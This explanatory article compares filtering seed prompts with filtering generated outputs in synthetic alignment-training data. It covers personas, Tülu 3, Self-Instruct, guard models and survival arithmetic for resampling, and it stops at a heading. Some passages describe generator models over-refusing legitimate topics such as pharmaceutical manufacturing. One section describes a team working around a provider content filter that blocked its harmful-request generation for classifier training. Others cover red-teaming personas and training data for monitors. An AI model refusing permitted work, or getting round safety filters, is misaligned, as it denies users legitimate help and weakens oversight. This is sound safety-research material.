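# Filtering seed prompts and filtering outputs in synthetic data for AI alignment training

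## What are seeds and outputs, and where can a filter sit?

Developers build chat assistants in two phases. The first, pretraining, adjusts a language model's parameters until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. The second phase, post-training, turns it into an assistant using a far smaller and more deliberately chosen set of examples. Other language models now write much of this set, starting from short pieces of text called seeds, such as a description of an imaginary person, a topic, a document, or a sample task. To keep harmful material out of training, a developer can discard suspect seeds before a model writes from them (seed filtering) or discard suspect text after the model has written it (output filtering).

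### What the examples are for

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of a prompt (the user's request) and a response (the assistant's answer). Training raises the probability the model assigns to each response given its prompt, so the model learns to imitate the responses, including any refusals.

Preference training needs two responses to one prompt and a mark showing which is better. In the older version, developers fit a separate reward model to such comparisons and then optimise the assistant to score well with it. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model. Write x for the prompt, y_c for the chosen response, y_r for the rejected one, π for the model in training and π_ref for a frozen copy of it from before. DPO then maximises, on average over the dataset,

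log σ( β [ log π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x) − log π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x) ] )

where σ is the logistic function and β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. The score rises when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The rejected response is therefore a working part of the data. A harmful answer in that slot shows the model what to avoid, and a filter that deletes every harmful answer deletes that contrast too.

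In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses during training and receives a reward for each. The reward may come from a reward model, or from a program that checks a maths answer against the known result. Developers prepare only the prompts in advance, so there are no responses to filter before training starts.

### Why models write the data

The most obvious reason to use synthetic data is that it costs less. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated that a human-labelled preference example costs about $1.30, based on the crowdworker bill of an earlier project, while a synthetic one costs $0.0102 for general helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation. They then trained three open models of seven or eight billion parameters on each kind of data at matched budgets. On helpfulness, synthetic data equalled or beat human data at every budget where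 they ran both. Human data did better only at $13,000, more than ten times the largest synthetic budget, and then for only two of the three models. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert gives looser estimates of $1 to $10 or more for a human preference label and under a cent for a model's.

Lambert dates the change to the arrival of GPT-4, because earlier models could not write or judge training data reliably. Price alone would therefore not have been enough. He also notes that leading companies still treat their human preference labels as a competitive asset.

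In the helpfulness runs, however, most of the gain from synthetic examples came from the first few hundred dollars spent, after which performance levelled off or, for one model, fell. Banerjee and colleagues suspect the cause is a lack of new information, because a single small model wrote every example and a single judge labelled them all. They had already given the generator (the model that writes the data) a different persona for each conversation to make the conversations more varied. Without such help, generators tend to repeat a few patterns, and developers use seeds mainly to prevent this.

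### From a persona to a training example

A persona is a short description of a person. The largest collection is Persona Hub, from Tencent's AI laboratory. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) built its billion personas automatically from web data, as described in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*. The Decoder described two methods. In text-to-persona, a model infers a person from a web page. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) reports that the model was asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike the text. Persona-to-persona then derives new personas from their relationships to existing ones. Because the method starts from the web, it doesn't guarantee that the personas will be harmless. Tencent AI Lab first released 200,000 personas along with samples of generated data. In the *Persona Hub* (2024) repository, it warns that the data may contain unsafe content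 and leaves the checking to users.

Tülu 3, a set of models and training data from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is the standard example of a complete pipeline with every dataset open to inspection. It dates from late 2024 and its models are long surpassed, but few recipes since have been so fully documented. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) joined each of about 250,000 personas from Persona Hub to a synthesis instruction. For example, the persona "A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks" might be joined to the instruction "create a coding problem". GPT-4o, the generator, then wrote a problem such a person might pose, which became the prompt. A second call produced the response, from GPT-4o for maths and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Python. The prompt and response together made one example for supervised fine-tuning.

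For each prompt in the preference data, four models drawn from a pool each wrote a response. GPT-4o then rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest mean rating became the chosen one, and a random pick from the lower-scoring responses became the rejected one. GPT-4o did not rate harmlessness, so a well-written harmful answer could in principle score highest.

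Banerjee and colleagues used a shorter version of the same chain. It went from a Persona Hub persona to an opening request, then to two sampled responses to the final turn, and finally to a judge that voted 32 times on each pair, with the order of the responses shuffled.

The persona-made prompts and the safety prompts in the Tülu 3 data came from different sources, which matters for any argument about seed filtering.

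| Source of prompts | Dataset | Prompts used in supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | Advanced maths | 149,960 |
| Personas | Grade-school maths | 49,980 |
| Personas | Algebra | 20,000 |
| Personas | Python | 34,999 |
| Personas | Precise instruction-following | 29,980 |
| Safety sets | CoCoNot | 10,983 |
| Safety sets | WildJailbreak | 50,000 |
| Safety sets | WildGuardMix | 50,000 |
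| All sources | | 939,344 |

The persona sets total 284,919 prompts, or 30% of the mixture, and the safety sets total 110,983, or about 12%. Most of the rest came from public collections, including 100,000 real conversations from the WildChat dataset. According to Ai2's release announcement, *Tülu 3* (2024), 57% of all prompts came from public resources and 43% from Ai2's own synthetic generation.

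The safety prompts included direct harmful requests, adversarial ones with a disguised aim, and harmless ones. Some came from real users and human annotators, and others came from GPT models. CoCoNot covers requests that an assistant should not simply comply with, including unsafe, incomplete, and unanswerable ones.

When Lambert and colleagues retrained their 8-billion-parameter model without the persona data, its average on six safety tests rose only slightly, from 93.1 to 93.9 (higher is safer), while its score for following precise instructions fell from 72.8 to 53.6. Without the safety sets, the safety average dropped to 74.7. The personas were used to generate prompts such as algebra problems, so a safety filter on them would have had little harmful material to catch and could have reduced variety somewhat.

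That division of labour no longer holds everywhere. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas, a newer collection, bases its personas on census and administrative statistics instead of web pages. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), an NVIDIA training recipe uses the American set for both general chat and safety data. In such a recipe, filtering the personas affects which safety examples it produces.

### When outputs become seeds

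In the persona pipeline, material flows one way, so a bad persona can spoil only the prompts written from it. The older *Self-Instruct* pipeline (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) has no such limit, because it reuses generated tasks to produce new ones. The researchers started with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote by hand. At each step they drew eight tasks from the pool, six human-written and two generated earlier, and prompted GPT-3 with them as examples. GPT-3 wrote new tasks, then answers to them, and the tasks that survived filtering went back into the pool. The loop ended with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked instances.

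If the handwritten tasks are drawn uniformly, each appears in 6 out of every 175 steps, or 3.4%, so one bad task would have been in the prompt for about 1,800 of the final instructions. In many of those cases it would not have affected GPT-3's output. But any generated instructions that resembled it joined the pool and could serve as examples in turn, so removing the original halfway through would not have undone its influence.

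The filters in the loop were not designed to stop this. One rejected a new instruction if its word overlap with any existing instruction reached 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. This blocks near-copies, but a theme can still spread in new wording. Another filter dropped instructions with words such as "image" or "graph", which a text-only model could not handle. The rest caught malformed or duplicate items. None checked for harm, and Wang and colleagues are concerned that the loop could amplify social biases.

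In their quality check, an expert reviewed 200 generated instructions, each with one instance, and judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable. Sound prompts often led to bad responses, which no filter on seeds or prompts could have found.

### Four places for a filter

Hwanjun Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how alignment data comes about, writes a dataset as the result of three draws. A prompt x comes from a task distribution P(x), a set of responses y from a synthesis strategy S(y|x), and preference signals s from an evaluator E(s|x,y). In a seeded pipeline P is itself a product. If Q(z) is the distribution of seeds and G(x|z) the generator's distribution of prompts given a seed, then

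P(x) = Σ_z Q(z) G(x|z)

and there are four points at which a developer can remove something.

A seed filter changes Q but not G. It removes everything the generator would have written from a rejected seed, good or bad, and does not stop harmful prompts from arising from accepted seeds. *Persona Generators* (2026) describes a system that drafts high-level descriptors and then expands them into full personas, and it recommends placing safety filters between the two steps. Each filtering decision matters more when each seed produces more examples. *NeMo Data Designer* cites NTT DATA, a Japanese firm that expanded 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, or about 300 per seed, so wrongly rejecting one seed would have lost about 300 examples.

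The next position is the generated prompt, where a filter can check the actual request. Lambert and colleagues filtered prompts to remove training items that overlapped with their test questions. They compared only the prompts because developers often regenerate the responses, and they removed 5.4% of the WildChat subset for overlap with safety tests. They did this to make the evaluation fair, but a safety filter at this stage works on the same text.

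A filter on responses can check what the assistant would learn to say. Tülu 3 used this stage to remove empty responses and responses that mentioned models or their developers.

Finally, a filter can check whether the preference label on a response pair is right. Banerjee and colleagues dropped pairs on which the judge's votes tied; their helpfulness set had 105,882 pairs before that step and 105,005 in its final form. Lambert and colleagues applied a stricter filter to a set of more than 66,000 pairs, each with a checkable constraint in the prompt. They kept only pairs whose chosen response met the constraint, which left about 26,000. The filtered set raised the instruction-following score by one point but slightly lowered the overall average, and they used an unverified set in the final mixture.

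A seed filter also saves the cost of generating text that a later filter would discard. At current prices, this is a weak reason to filter seeds when the generator is small. The whole helpfulness set of Banerjee and colleagues cost about $1,070 to write and judge, at $0.0102 a pair. The saving grows with larger generators and longer responses, but what each filter can detect and what it removes by mistake matter more.

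### Why "input filtering" is ambiguous

A generated prompt is the output of one step and the input of the next, so "input filtering" is ambiguous. It may mean screening personas to someone who starts from personas, or screening prompts to someone who starts from a ready-made list of them. Engineers who run a live assistant use it to mean screening users' messages before the model answers. The sources also use "input" differently. Wang and colleagues use it for a field inside a task, such as the sentence to check for grammar, while Tencent AI Lab uses it for prompts that a persona has helped to generate. The terms "seed filter" and "output filter at the prompt stage" distinguish two operations that could both be called "input filtering".

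The literature also divides over whether choosing prompts counts as a step. Lambert and colleagues make prompt selection the first of three stages in building preference data. Song's three stages are response synthesis, preference evaluation and preference instantiation (the conversion of judgments into a training signal), and prompts are taken as given from P. Song's survey lists "prompt-level alignment" among its open problems, but the term there means judging different prompts by different criteria. Prompt choice enters only in the practical advice, where Song recommends curating prompts that probe for failures if a deployment has strict safety requirements, and treats this as part of response synthesis. A seed filter therefore has no separate place in Song's scheme, because all of its effects are already in P before the first stage begins.

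### Guard models and safety measures

A filter at any of the four positions can be a word list, a general-purpose model with instructions, or a guard model. A guard model is a classifier trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe under a written policy, which might have separate headings for weapons, self-harm and fraud. The label depends on the policy as well as the text, so two guard models with different policies can disagree about a prompt even when both work correctly.

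Developers judge a filter's effect on the finished assistant by which requests the assistant refuses. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with, so a lower rate is safer. For example, a model that complies with 30 of 200 harmful requests has a rate of 15%. Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which the model declines harmless requests. It is most common on borderline prompts, which resemble harmful ones in wording or topic, such as a question about killing a stuck computer process.

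Neither a model's attack success rate nor its rate of refusing safe requests means much alone. For example, a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. The mix of training prompts can affect both rates. Lambert and colleagues report that contrastive prompts, which set harmless requests against ones the model should decline, helped keep Tülu 3 from refusing safe requests.

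## What can a filter tell from a seed alone?

A persona is often a single sentence, and when a seed filter runs on it the generator has not yet written anything. All the filter can produce is an estimate of how likely harm is. Let h(x) be 1 if a prompt x is harmful and 0 if it is not. With G(x|z) as before, each seed z has a harm rate

p(z) = Σ_x G(x|z) h(x)

which is the expected share of its prompts that turn out harmful. A perfect seed filter would rank seeds by p(z) and reject those above a threshold. Real filters guess at p(z) from the wording of the seed.

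### Word lists, classifiers and judges

The simplest way to guess whether a seed is bad is to check it against a word list and reject it if it contains a listed term. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its models, describes a pipeline that creates seeds from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts, by walking four to eight links from one entity to another. The pipeline uses a word list to help discard degenerate paths, which is a check on quality rather than safety. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *HACHIMI*, filtered for safety by running pattern rules and a toxicity filter over a collection of a million invented school students, and discarded or regenerated the personas these flagged. The collection deliberately includes students at high psychological risk, so a crude list of self-harm terms would have flagged some of the personas it most needed.

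A word list also works only in its own language. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used an English list of hostile terms, so it kept only the 777,453 conversations tagged as English and dropped more than a fifth of a million-conversation dataset. NVIDIA's persona collection comes in nine language variants, each of which would need its own list.

A topic classifier handles rewording better than string matching does, because it assigns a text to a category. *BingoGuard* (2025) divides harmful queries into 11 topics, such as weapons and privacy invasion, and 60 sub-topics. But its severity scale for responses rates discussion of a harmful subject, as in a newspaper article, below instructions for doing harm. The persona "a reporter who covers gun crime" shows the topic, but not whether the output will discuss the subject or give harmful instructions.

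Guard models can run on prompts without seeing a response. *CourtGuard* (2026) tests one of these, x-Guard, to see whether the request alone carries enough signal. A persona provides even less signal because it describes someone without requesting anything, and accuracy measured on user messages may not hold for personas.

A general model acting as judge is easier to adapt. *GSPR* (2025) prompts a model to go through every category in a written policy and explain the label on a user's message. *CourtGuard* does something similar with GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a model specialised for safety judgments, putting the policy in one part of the input and the text to be judged in another. A developer could substitute a policy written for personas without retraining anything. Writing that policy is the hard part, because it has to define which kinds of *people* are unacceptable, and it is not obvious how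 to classify a soldier or a man who served time for fraud.

### Limits on what a persona can be

Developers can also generate fewer bad personas by restricting the attributes they build them from. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) used only demographic, behavioural and preference attributes, and researchers then checked the generated personas by hand. The roughly 53 million personas in NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* are too many to check that way. Their facts are based on census data, with more than 560 occupations in the American set, and their personalities are based on five standard traits, each described mildly. Someone very low in openness, for example, "strongly prefers routine and the familiar". A language model then writes the skills, hobbies and career goals, which are less tightly restricted than the facts.

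Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DEEPPERSONA*, built a tree of 8,496 human attributes from conversations with chatbots. They call it the "control surface" of their system because it determines which attributes the system can sample. They draw age, gender, occupation and location from fixed tables, because a language model choosing these values falls back on majority-culture defaults. They wanted varied personas, but a developer could also remove a branch of the tree to keep an attribute out of every later persona.

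Attribute limits can also be used to elicit harmful behaviour. *CompanionSafe* (2026), an evaluation of AI companions, has a model choose the permitted attribute values for each safety dimension and explain how each value helps elicit the harmful behaviour. A separate reviewer model, told to ignore safety, checks whether the attributes could belong to one real person. A developer could turn this method into a seed filter by asking the first model for values that make the harmful behaviour less likely.

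None of these limits binds later users of the personas. *EvoCorps* (2026), a study of polarised online debate, curated 200 malicious personas from NVIDIA's collection. One is Kathy, aged 62, of Melbourne, Kentucky, whose profession is "Violence Incitement Specialist". Census tables don't list that profession, so it was presumably added during the adaptation.

### Persona Generators and the case for filtering early

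The clearest argument for putting a safety filter on seeds comes from *Persona Generators*, a Google DeepMind paper that set out to make personas more extreme. Its simulated populations are meant for testing products and studying opinion. The paper argues that existing methods match the average user, while rare users cause many of the serious failures. It therefore aims for "support coverage", meaning that a population should reach every part of the range of possible views, however few people hold them.

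Their system takes a context, such as public attitudes to advanced AI, and usually two or three axes along which people differ. A language model first writes a short descriptor for each persona, one after another, fixing where that person stands on each axis. It then expands all the descriptors into full personas in parallel. The team produced the final program by running AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite code and keeps the versions that score best, for 500 iterations. To score a version, they had it produce 25 personas for each of a batch of questionnaires, simulated the personas' answers, and computed six measures of how widely the answers spread.

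On ten questionnaires held out of the search, the best program covered 82% of the space of possible answers, against 73% for the best alternative. The team also compared 100 personas with 1,000 real people on a standard personality test. The personas covered 62.9% of the human range, against 51.5% for a sample from NVIDIA's collection. The extra spread was mostly realistic, since 98% of the 100 personas stayed within human bounds.

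The new personas were also less pleasant. Chat models learn to be agreeable from human preferences, and the personas they write are agreeable too. When the team simulated a car crash, personas from the older methods stayed polite and cooperative even when a car was badly damaged. Two drivers from the new set traded insults until one demanded the police. Real populations include hostile people, so a program rewarded for covering the full range of people will produce hostile personas too. The team warns that the method can surface "biased, hostile, or antisocial personas" that preference training normally suppresses.

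This is why they recommend a filter between the stages and call the first stage a "natural control point". After that stage, each persona is a short descriptor with an explicit position on each axis, so a developer can forbid a region of an axis or run a classifier over the descriptors before expanding them. The filter doesn't require changing the program or repeating the search, which took about three days and 25 million model calls.

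This is a proposal, and the paper reports no experiment with such a filter. The published examples give some reason to doubt it. One persona, Elias, is a former electrician who lost his job to automation and scores 0.91 on perceiving advanced AI as a threat. He responds by looking for a protest to join or a petition to sign. A cap on that axis would remove a law-abiding critic and some of the coverage the method is meant to provide. A harmless descriptor could also still grow into a troubling persona, because the second stage adds detail after the filter has run. None of the experiments measures how often a hostile persona leads to a harmful training prompt, since the simulated people answer questionnaires and react to situations.

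### What an early decision saves

Filtering seeds still has practical advantages. Rejecting a seed removes everything that would have been generated from it, so each decision has a larger effect when seeds are reused. NVIDIA describes its personas as a library to generate once and reuse, and its training recipes use them for long documents, tool use, formal logic, general chat and safety refusals, so removing one persona from the library removes it from all of these. With ten prompts per persona, a seed filter also makes a tenth as many decisions as a prompt filter, on shorter texts.

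Filtering on the seed alone also means that nobody has to generate the harmful text. A well-behaved generator may refuse to write it, so developers who need harmful examples often turn to a model without safety training. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) used one for the first three stages of its pipeline. Refusals can also act as an unplanned seed filter. Graphwise's *LLM Content Safety and Filtering Issues* (2026), a help page for software that builds topic hierarchies, warns customers that the model may refuse legitimate work on pharmaceutical manufacturing or the detection of financial crime. A pipeline that silently skips refused seeds would lose those topics.

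### Burglars and nurses

A seed filter is limited because p(z) is rarely close to 0 or 1. A burglar persona may lead the generator to ask how locks work, which any locksmith's website explains, and a nurse persona may lead it to ask for a dose that would kill without detection. A persona only partly determines what the user wants. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* describes classifier training data that keeps the two separate. The researchers had a model write 200 scenarios and ten one-sentence personas plausible in both harmful and harmless conversations. They crossed every persona and scenario with both labels and requested 15 dialogues for each combination. By design, a filter that looked only at the personas could do no better than chance.

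*Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same division when it simulates abusive users of online forums. One part of each persona describes an ordinary identity, with hobbies, occupation and favourite topics, and another describes the harmful strategy. A filter that received only the identity would pass most of these personas.

The one direct measurement comes from *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025), which classified the personas behind its most effective harmful prompts by attitude and found 49% neutral, 47% positive and 2.4% negative. The paper does not report how common negative personas were among all the personas used, so the figures can't show whether they are riskier than others. But whatever the base rate, a filter that rejected every negative persona would have removed only 2.4% of those prompts. *AutoRed* asked for harmful prompts from every persona, and in ordinary generation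 a hostile persona probably has more effect on whether the output is harmful.

### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer generates ten prompts from each of 100,000 personas. Of these, 1,000 are overtly harmful and yield harmful prompts 60% of the time, while the other 99,000 do so 1% of the time. The overtly harmful personas produce 10,000 prompts, of which 6,000 are harmful. The rest produce 990,000, of which 9,900 are harmful. A filter that removes every overtly harmful persona and no others eliminates 6,000 of the 15,900 harmful prompts, or 38%, along with 4,000 harmless ones. Most of the harmful prompts come from personas that gave no cause for suspicion, because there are so many of them.

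In general, if a fraction f of personas is overtly harmful with harm rate a, and the rest have harm rate b, the share of harmful prompts that this flawless filter removes is

R = f·a / (f·a + (1 − f)·b)

| Overtly harmful personas | Their harm rate | Harm rate of the rest | Harmful prompts removed | Share removed | Harmless prompts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 1% | 6,000 of 15,900 | 38% | 4,000 |
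| 1,000 | 60% | 0.1% | 6,000 of 6,990 | 86% | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 5% | 6,000 of 55,500 | 11% | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 1% | 2,000 of 11,900 | 17% | 8,000 |
| 10,000 | 60% | 1% | 60,000 of 69,000 | 87% | 40,000 |

The result depends most on the harm rate of the ordinary personas. If 1% of personas are overtly harmful and 60% of their prompts are harmful, the filter removes more than half of all harmful prompts only if the rate among the other personas is below about 0.6%. As a rough comparison with real users, *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of publicly shared chatbot conversations, reports toxic user content in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations, depending on the detector. That measure overstates the rate of harmful requests because it includes rudeness and counts whole conversations. A generator that writes polite prompts for routine tasks should fall well below it, though one that imitated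 real users faithfully might not.

The developer's instruction to the generator changes both rates. If the instruction is to write an algebra problem, as in Tülu 3, the filter only discards good data. If the instruction is to write something an assistant should refuse, as in NVIDIA's safety-refusal set, nearly every persona yields a harmful prompt, and removing 1% of personas removes about 1% of the harmful prompts, which the developer wanted anyway. Seed filtering works best between these extremes, when the instruction is open-ended, the generator is cautious with ordinary personas, and the seeds come from an unscreened source with many overtly bad entries.

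A filter that makes mistakes removes fewer harmful prompts and more harmless ones. Suppose it catches 90% of the overtly harmful personas in the original example and wrongly rejects 1% of the others. It then removes 5,499 harmful prompts, or 35%, but the loss of harmless prompts more than triples, to 13,401. Over half of the personas it rejects are ordinary ones. A better classifier would make fewer of these errors, but even a flawless one would remove only 38% of the harmful prompts.

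A filter can tell more from a seed that nearly states the request. When the seed is an example task, like the 175 that started Self-Instruct, its wording shows much of what the generator will imitate, and p(z) is closer to 0 or 1. Filtering such seeds works almost as well as filtering prompts, as long as the generator stays close to its examples.

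## How does filtering outputs change the data?

Once the generator has written a response, a filter can check the text itself. For example, it can check whether the answer gives a lethal dose, regardless of whether the persona was a burglar or a nurse. It is harder to decide what to do with the prompt when its response fails. A pipeline can drop the prompt or try again, and either choice affects which prompts end up in the data, often without anyone intending it.

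### Ways to judge a response

To filter with a guard model, a developer gives it each prompt with its response and drops the pair if the model labels it "unsafe". The model usually also returns a category of harm. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran Meta's Llama-Guard-2 over two datasets they had generated with Llama 3 models. It flagged less than 1% of each. In the larger set, about three-quarters of the flags were for "specialized advice", which covers financial, medical and legal answers as well as assurances that something dangerous is safe. Violent crime accounted for 0.001% of the data. Deleting everything flagged would therefore have removed mostly advice, some of it perhaps harmless.

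When a general model judges outputs, the policy in its instructions depends on what the data is for. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes training data for a guard model, which needs unsafe examples, so an LLM judge and keyword checks removed refusals and safe responses and kept the harmful ones.

A developer can filter responses by setting a cut-off for their reward model scores. Xu and colleagues offered two ways to do this. The first keeps a response if it scores above −12 on the reward model's own scale. The second gets another answer to the same prompt from the Llama 3 base model, which has had no chat training, and keeps the original response only if it scores higher. This comparison makes some allowance for prompts on which every answer scores low.

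Reward scores reflect general quality, so they are an imprecise safety filter, and they are noisy even as a measure of quality. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, applied FsfairX, the reward model that Xu and colleagues had used, to five public preference datasets. In four of them, it scored the chosen response above the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. They suspect that some of the original choices were arbitrary or were between near-identical responses. They found that filtering on reward alone was not enough, and combined it with ratings of the prompts.

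### Resampling and the prompts it loses

When a response fails a filter, a pipeline can draw another instead of deleting the prompt. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* when testing whether models side too readily with users who describe personal conflicts. A judge checked that each response engaged with the user's question, because small models sometimes criticised the grammar or continued the user's story instead. The researchers redrew each failed response and dropped a prompt after five failures.

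Suppose each response to a prompt passes with probability a, independently of the others, and the pipeline draws up to n of them. All n fail with probability (1 − a)^n, so the prompt survives with probability

s = 1 − (1 − a)^n

| Chance that one response passes | Prompts surviving 1 draw | 5 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | nearly 100% |
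| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

Filtering responses therefore also filters prompts. If P(x) is the distribution of prompts before filtering and s(x) is the chance that prompt x survives, the distribution afterwards is proportional to P(x)s(x). The two distributions match only if every prompt has the same chance of survival.

In a hypothetical dataset, 10% of the prompts are sensitive. Responses to these prompts pass the filter 10% of the time, while responses to the rest pass 95% of the time. If the pipeline draws five responses per prompt and keeps one that passes, sensitive prompts shrink to 4.4% of the data, compared with 1.2% if it draws only one. An engineer who checked only the total in the five-draw pipeline would see 94% of prompts survive and might conclude that the filter had little effect.

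The formula also overestimates how many prompts survive when their pass rates vary. If half the sensitive prompts pass 20% of the time and the other half never pass, the average is still 10%, but only 34% of the prompts get at least one passing response in five draws, instead of 41%. Repeated draws help only if the responses differ. Xu and colleagues generated responses by always taking the most likely next word, so a second draw would normally reproduce the first.

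Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied their five-try rule to test prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to training data. They plot how many prompts the rule dropped for each method, a number few pipelines record. The count matters because models that relied on an added instruction, such as "Be critical", often failed the check, so their scores may rest on a somewhat different set of prompts than the other methods' scores.

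### Revising a response instead of deleting it

A pipeline can also keep the prompt, tell the generator what was wrong with its response and ask for a rewrite. In *CasualSynth*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps, using synthetic records with no safety content. Each seed was a list of facts drawn from a causal model, such as an imaginary intensive-care patient's readings. A language model turned the list into prose, and a checker extracted the facts from it and compared them with the list. If the list had a temperature of 39°C but the text described a patient without a fever, the next request pointed out the mismatch.

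Llama-3.1-70B passed on the first try for 82% of typical seeds but only 18% of atypical ones. The model tended to replace unusual combinations of facts with the most common ones in its pretraining data. Deleting the failures would have removed mainly atypical cases.

| Generator and seeds | First try | Within 5 tries, with feedback | Within 10 tries, with feedback | Formula's prediction for 10 tries without feedback |
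|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, typical | 82% | 98% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, atypical | 18% | 72% | 88% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B, typical | 55% | 81% | 89% | nearly 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, atypical | 5% | 35% | 58% | 40% |

The last column applies the survival formula to the first-try rates to predict the results of blind resampling. On atypical seeds, the small model with feedback clearly beat the prediction, while the large model ended up close to it. Feedback probably helped more than the table suggests, because the formula overstates what blind resampling can do when some seeds are much harder than others. Difficulty was also uneven among typical seeds, which fell short of the prediction even with feedback, so some of them must have failed repeatedly.

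Revision can make the data worse when the filter is too strict. Cheng and colleagues raised the threshold of the model that checked free text from 0.85 to 0.95. The share of accepted texts with an error fell from 1.8% to 0.8%, but the share of correct texts that the checker accepted also fell, from 96% to 78%. The generator then rewrote texts that had been right, and the accuracy of the finished dataset dropped from 99.1% to 94.3%. A safety filter that rejected sound answers could plausibly do similar damage by making each rewrite more cautious than the last, though Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

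They recommend keeping a log of seeds that still fail. A developer can use it to give more weight to passing examples from groups with low pass rates, or to send the failed seeds to a larger model. In one setup, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote first and the 70-billion-parameter model handled only atypical seeds that had failed three times, which cut the cost of running the larger model about elevenfold. But reweighting cannot restore a kind of prompt that never passes, because there are no passing examples to weight.

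Cheng and colleagues argue that in safety-critical fields, an incomplete dataset is better than a complete one with errors. This is a good reason to delete a harmful response that a model would otherwise learn to imitate, but a weaker reason to delete the prompt, which could often be kept and paired with a better response.

### Preference pairs need a failure too

Preference training needs both a good and a bad response to each prompt. For training, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt. A model played the user and three other people affected by the conflict, each of whom could veto a response. The researchers then paired responses that everyone accepted with responses that at least one person vetoed.

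A prompt produces no pair if all its responses pass or all fail. With the same assumptions as before, it survives with probability

1 − a^n − (1 − a)^n

With ten sampled responses, a prompt whose responses pass half the time almost always yields a pair of one passing and one failing response. At a pass rate of 10%, 65% of prompts yield a pair, and at 95% only 40% do. A pass-or-fail judge that accepts nearly everything can therefore remove more of the ordinary prompts than of the sensitive ones, the reverse of what happens in supervised fine-tuning. The Tülu 3 pipeline largely avoids this by rating responses from 1 to 5, so the best of four responses can be the preferred one even when all four are acceptable.

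In practice the low end caused more trouble. In a sample from the first round of training with Qwen3-8B, the simulated people vetoed about 85% of the responses that took an explicit side. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had varied the candidates to make an acceptable one more likely. Some were ordinary answers, some took the viewpoint of another person in the conflict, and some answered a retelling of the user's story from someone else's perspective. When they ran the same procedure with Llama 3.1 8B, the simulated people vetoed every response, which left no pairs to train on. The researchers got it working by having Claude Code, a coding agent, adjust the instructions and settings for each new model.

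### When the generator refuses

The pass rate depends on the generator as well as the filter. If the generator refuses a prompt with probability r, the filter discards refusals, and other responses pass with probability q, then

a = (1 − r)q

If a generator refuses a prompt 90% of the time, and the filter rejects refusals and accepts 95% of other answers, each draw has a 9.5% chance of passing. After five draws, 61% of such prompts have no accepted answer and drop out of the data. Someone who audited the filter's decisions on real answers would find it lenient, because most of the loss comes from the generator's refusals, which rarely appear in records of what the pipeline filtered.

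A company that sells access to a model may add its own filter. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, encountered one while building a Polish safety classifier. Most of their existing data consisted of statements, so they generated harmful requests phrased as commands, using OpenAI's gpt-5-chat through Microsoft's Azure service. They obtained 340 examples for crime and, after removing 12 refusals, 272 for sexual content. For self-harm, Azure's content filter let through only 14 of 200 requests.

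They wrote a program that combined lists of verbs, targets, actions and contexts into 200 grammatical Polish commands, rather than trying to get around the block. Templates like these can fill the category, but the examples vary only as much as the lists allow. Synthetic text of all kinds made up 41% of the classifier's self-harm examples, compared with 11% for sexual content and 7% for crime. Self-harm therefore relied most on synthetic text, even though it was the category where the language model could contribute least.

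The problem was obvious to Górski and colleagues because they were generating one category at a time and 93% of the requests failed. A pipeline that covered thousands of topics could lose its self-harm examples to the same block and still reach its target size, so the loss could go unnoticed.

*AprielGuard* avoided refusals by using the open model Mixtral-8x7B and in-house models without safety training. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) warns that when a developer asks an ordinary chat model for "unsafe" examples, the results reflect that model's training rather than the policy the developer wants to teach.

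The same bias appears outside safety. *NaiAD* (2026), which describes a dataset about advertising in chatbot answers, reports that chat models resisted writing deliberately flawed text. The remedy was to keep only samples whose scores matched the intended flaws. A filter like this can offset the generator's bias if the generator at least sometimes produces what the developer wants.

Whether to discard a refusal depends on the prompt. A refusal is a failed answer to a question about killing a stuck computer process, but it may be the right answer to a request for help with poisoning someone. A filter that treats every refusal as a failure also removes the appropriate ones.

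### Magpie: a pipeline with no seeds

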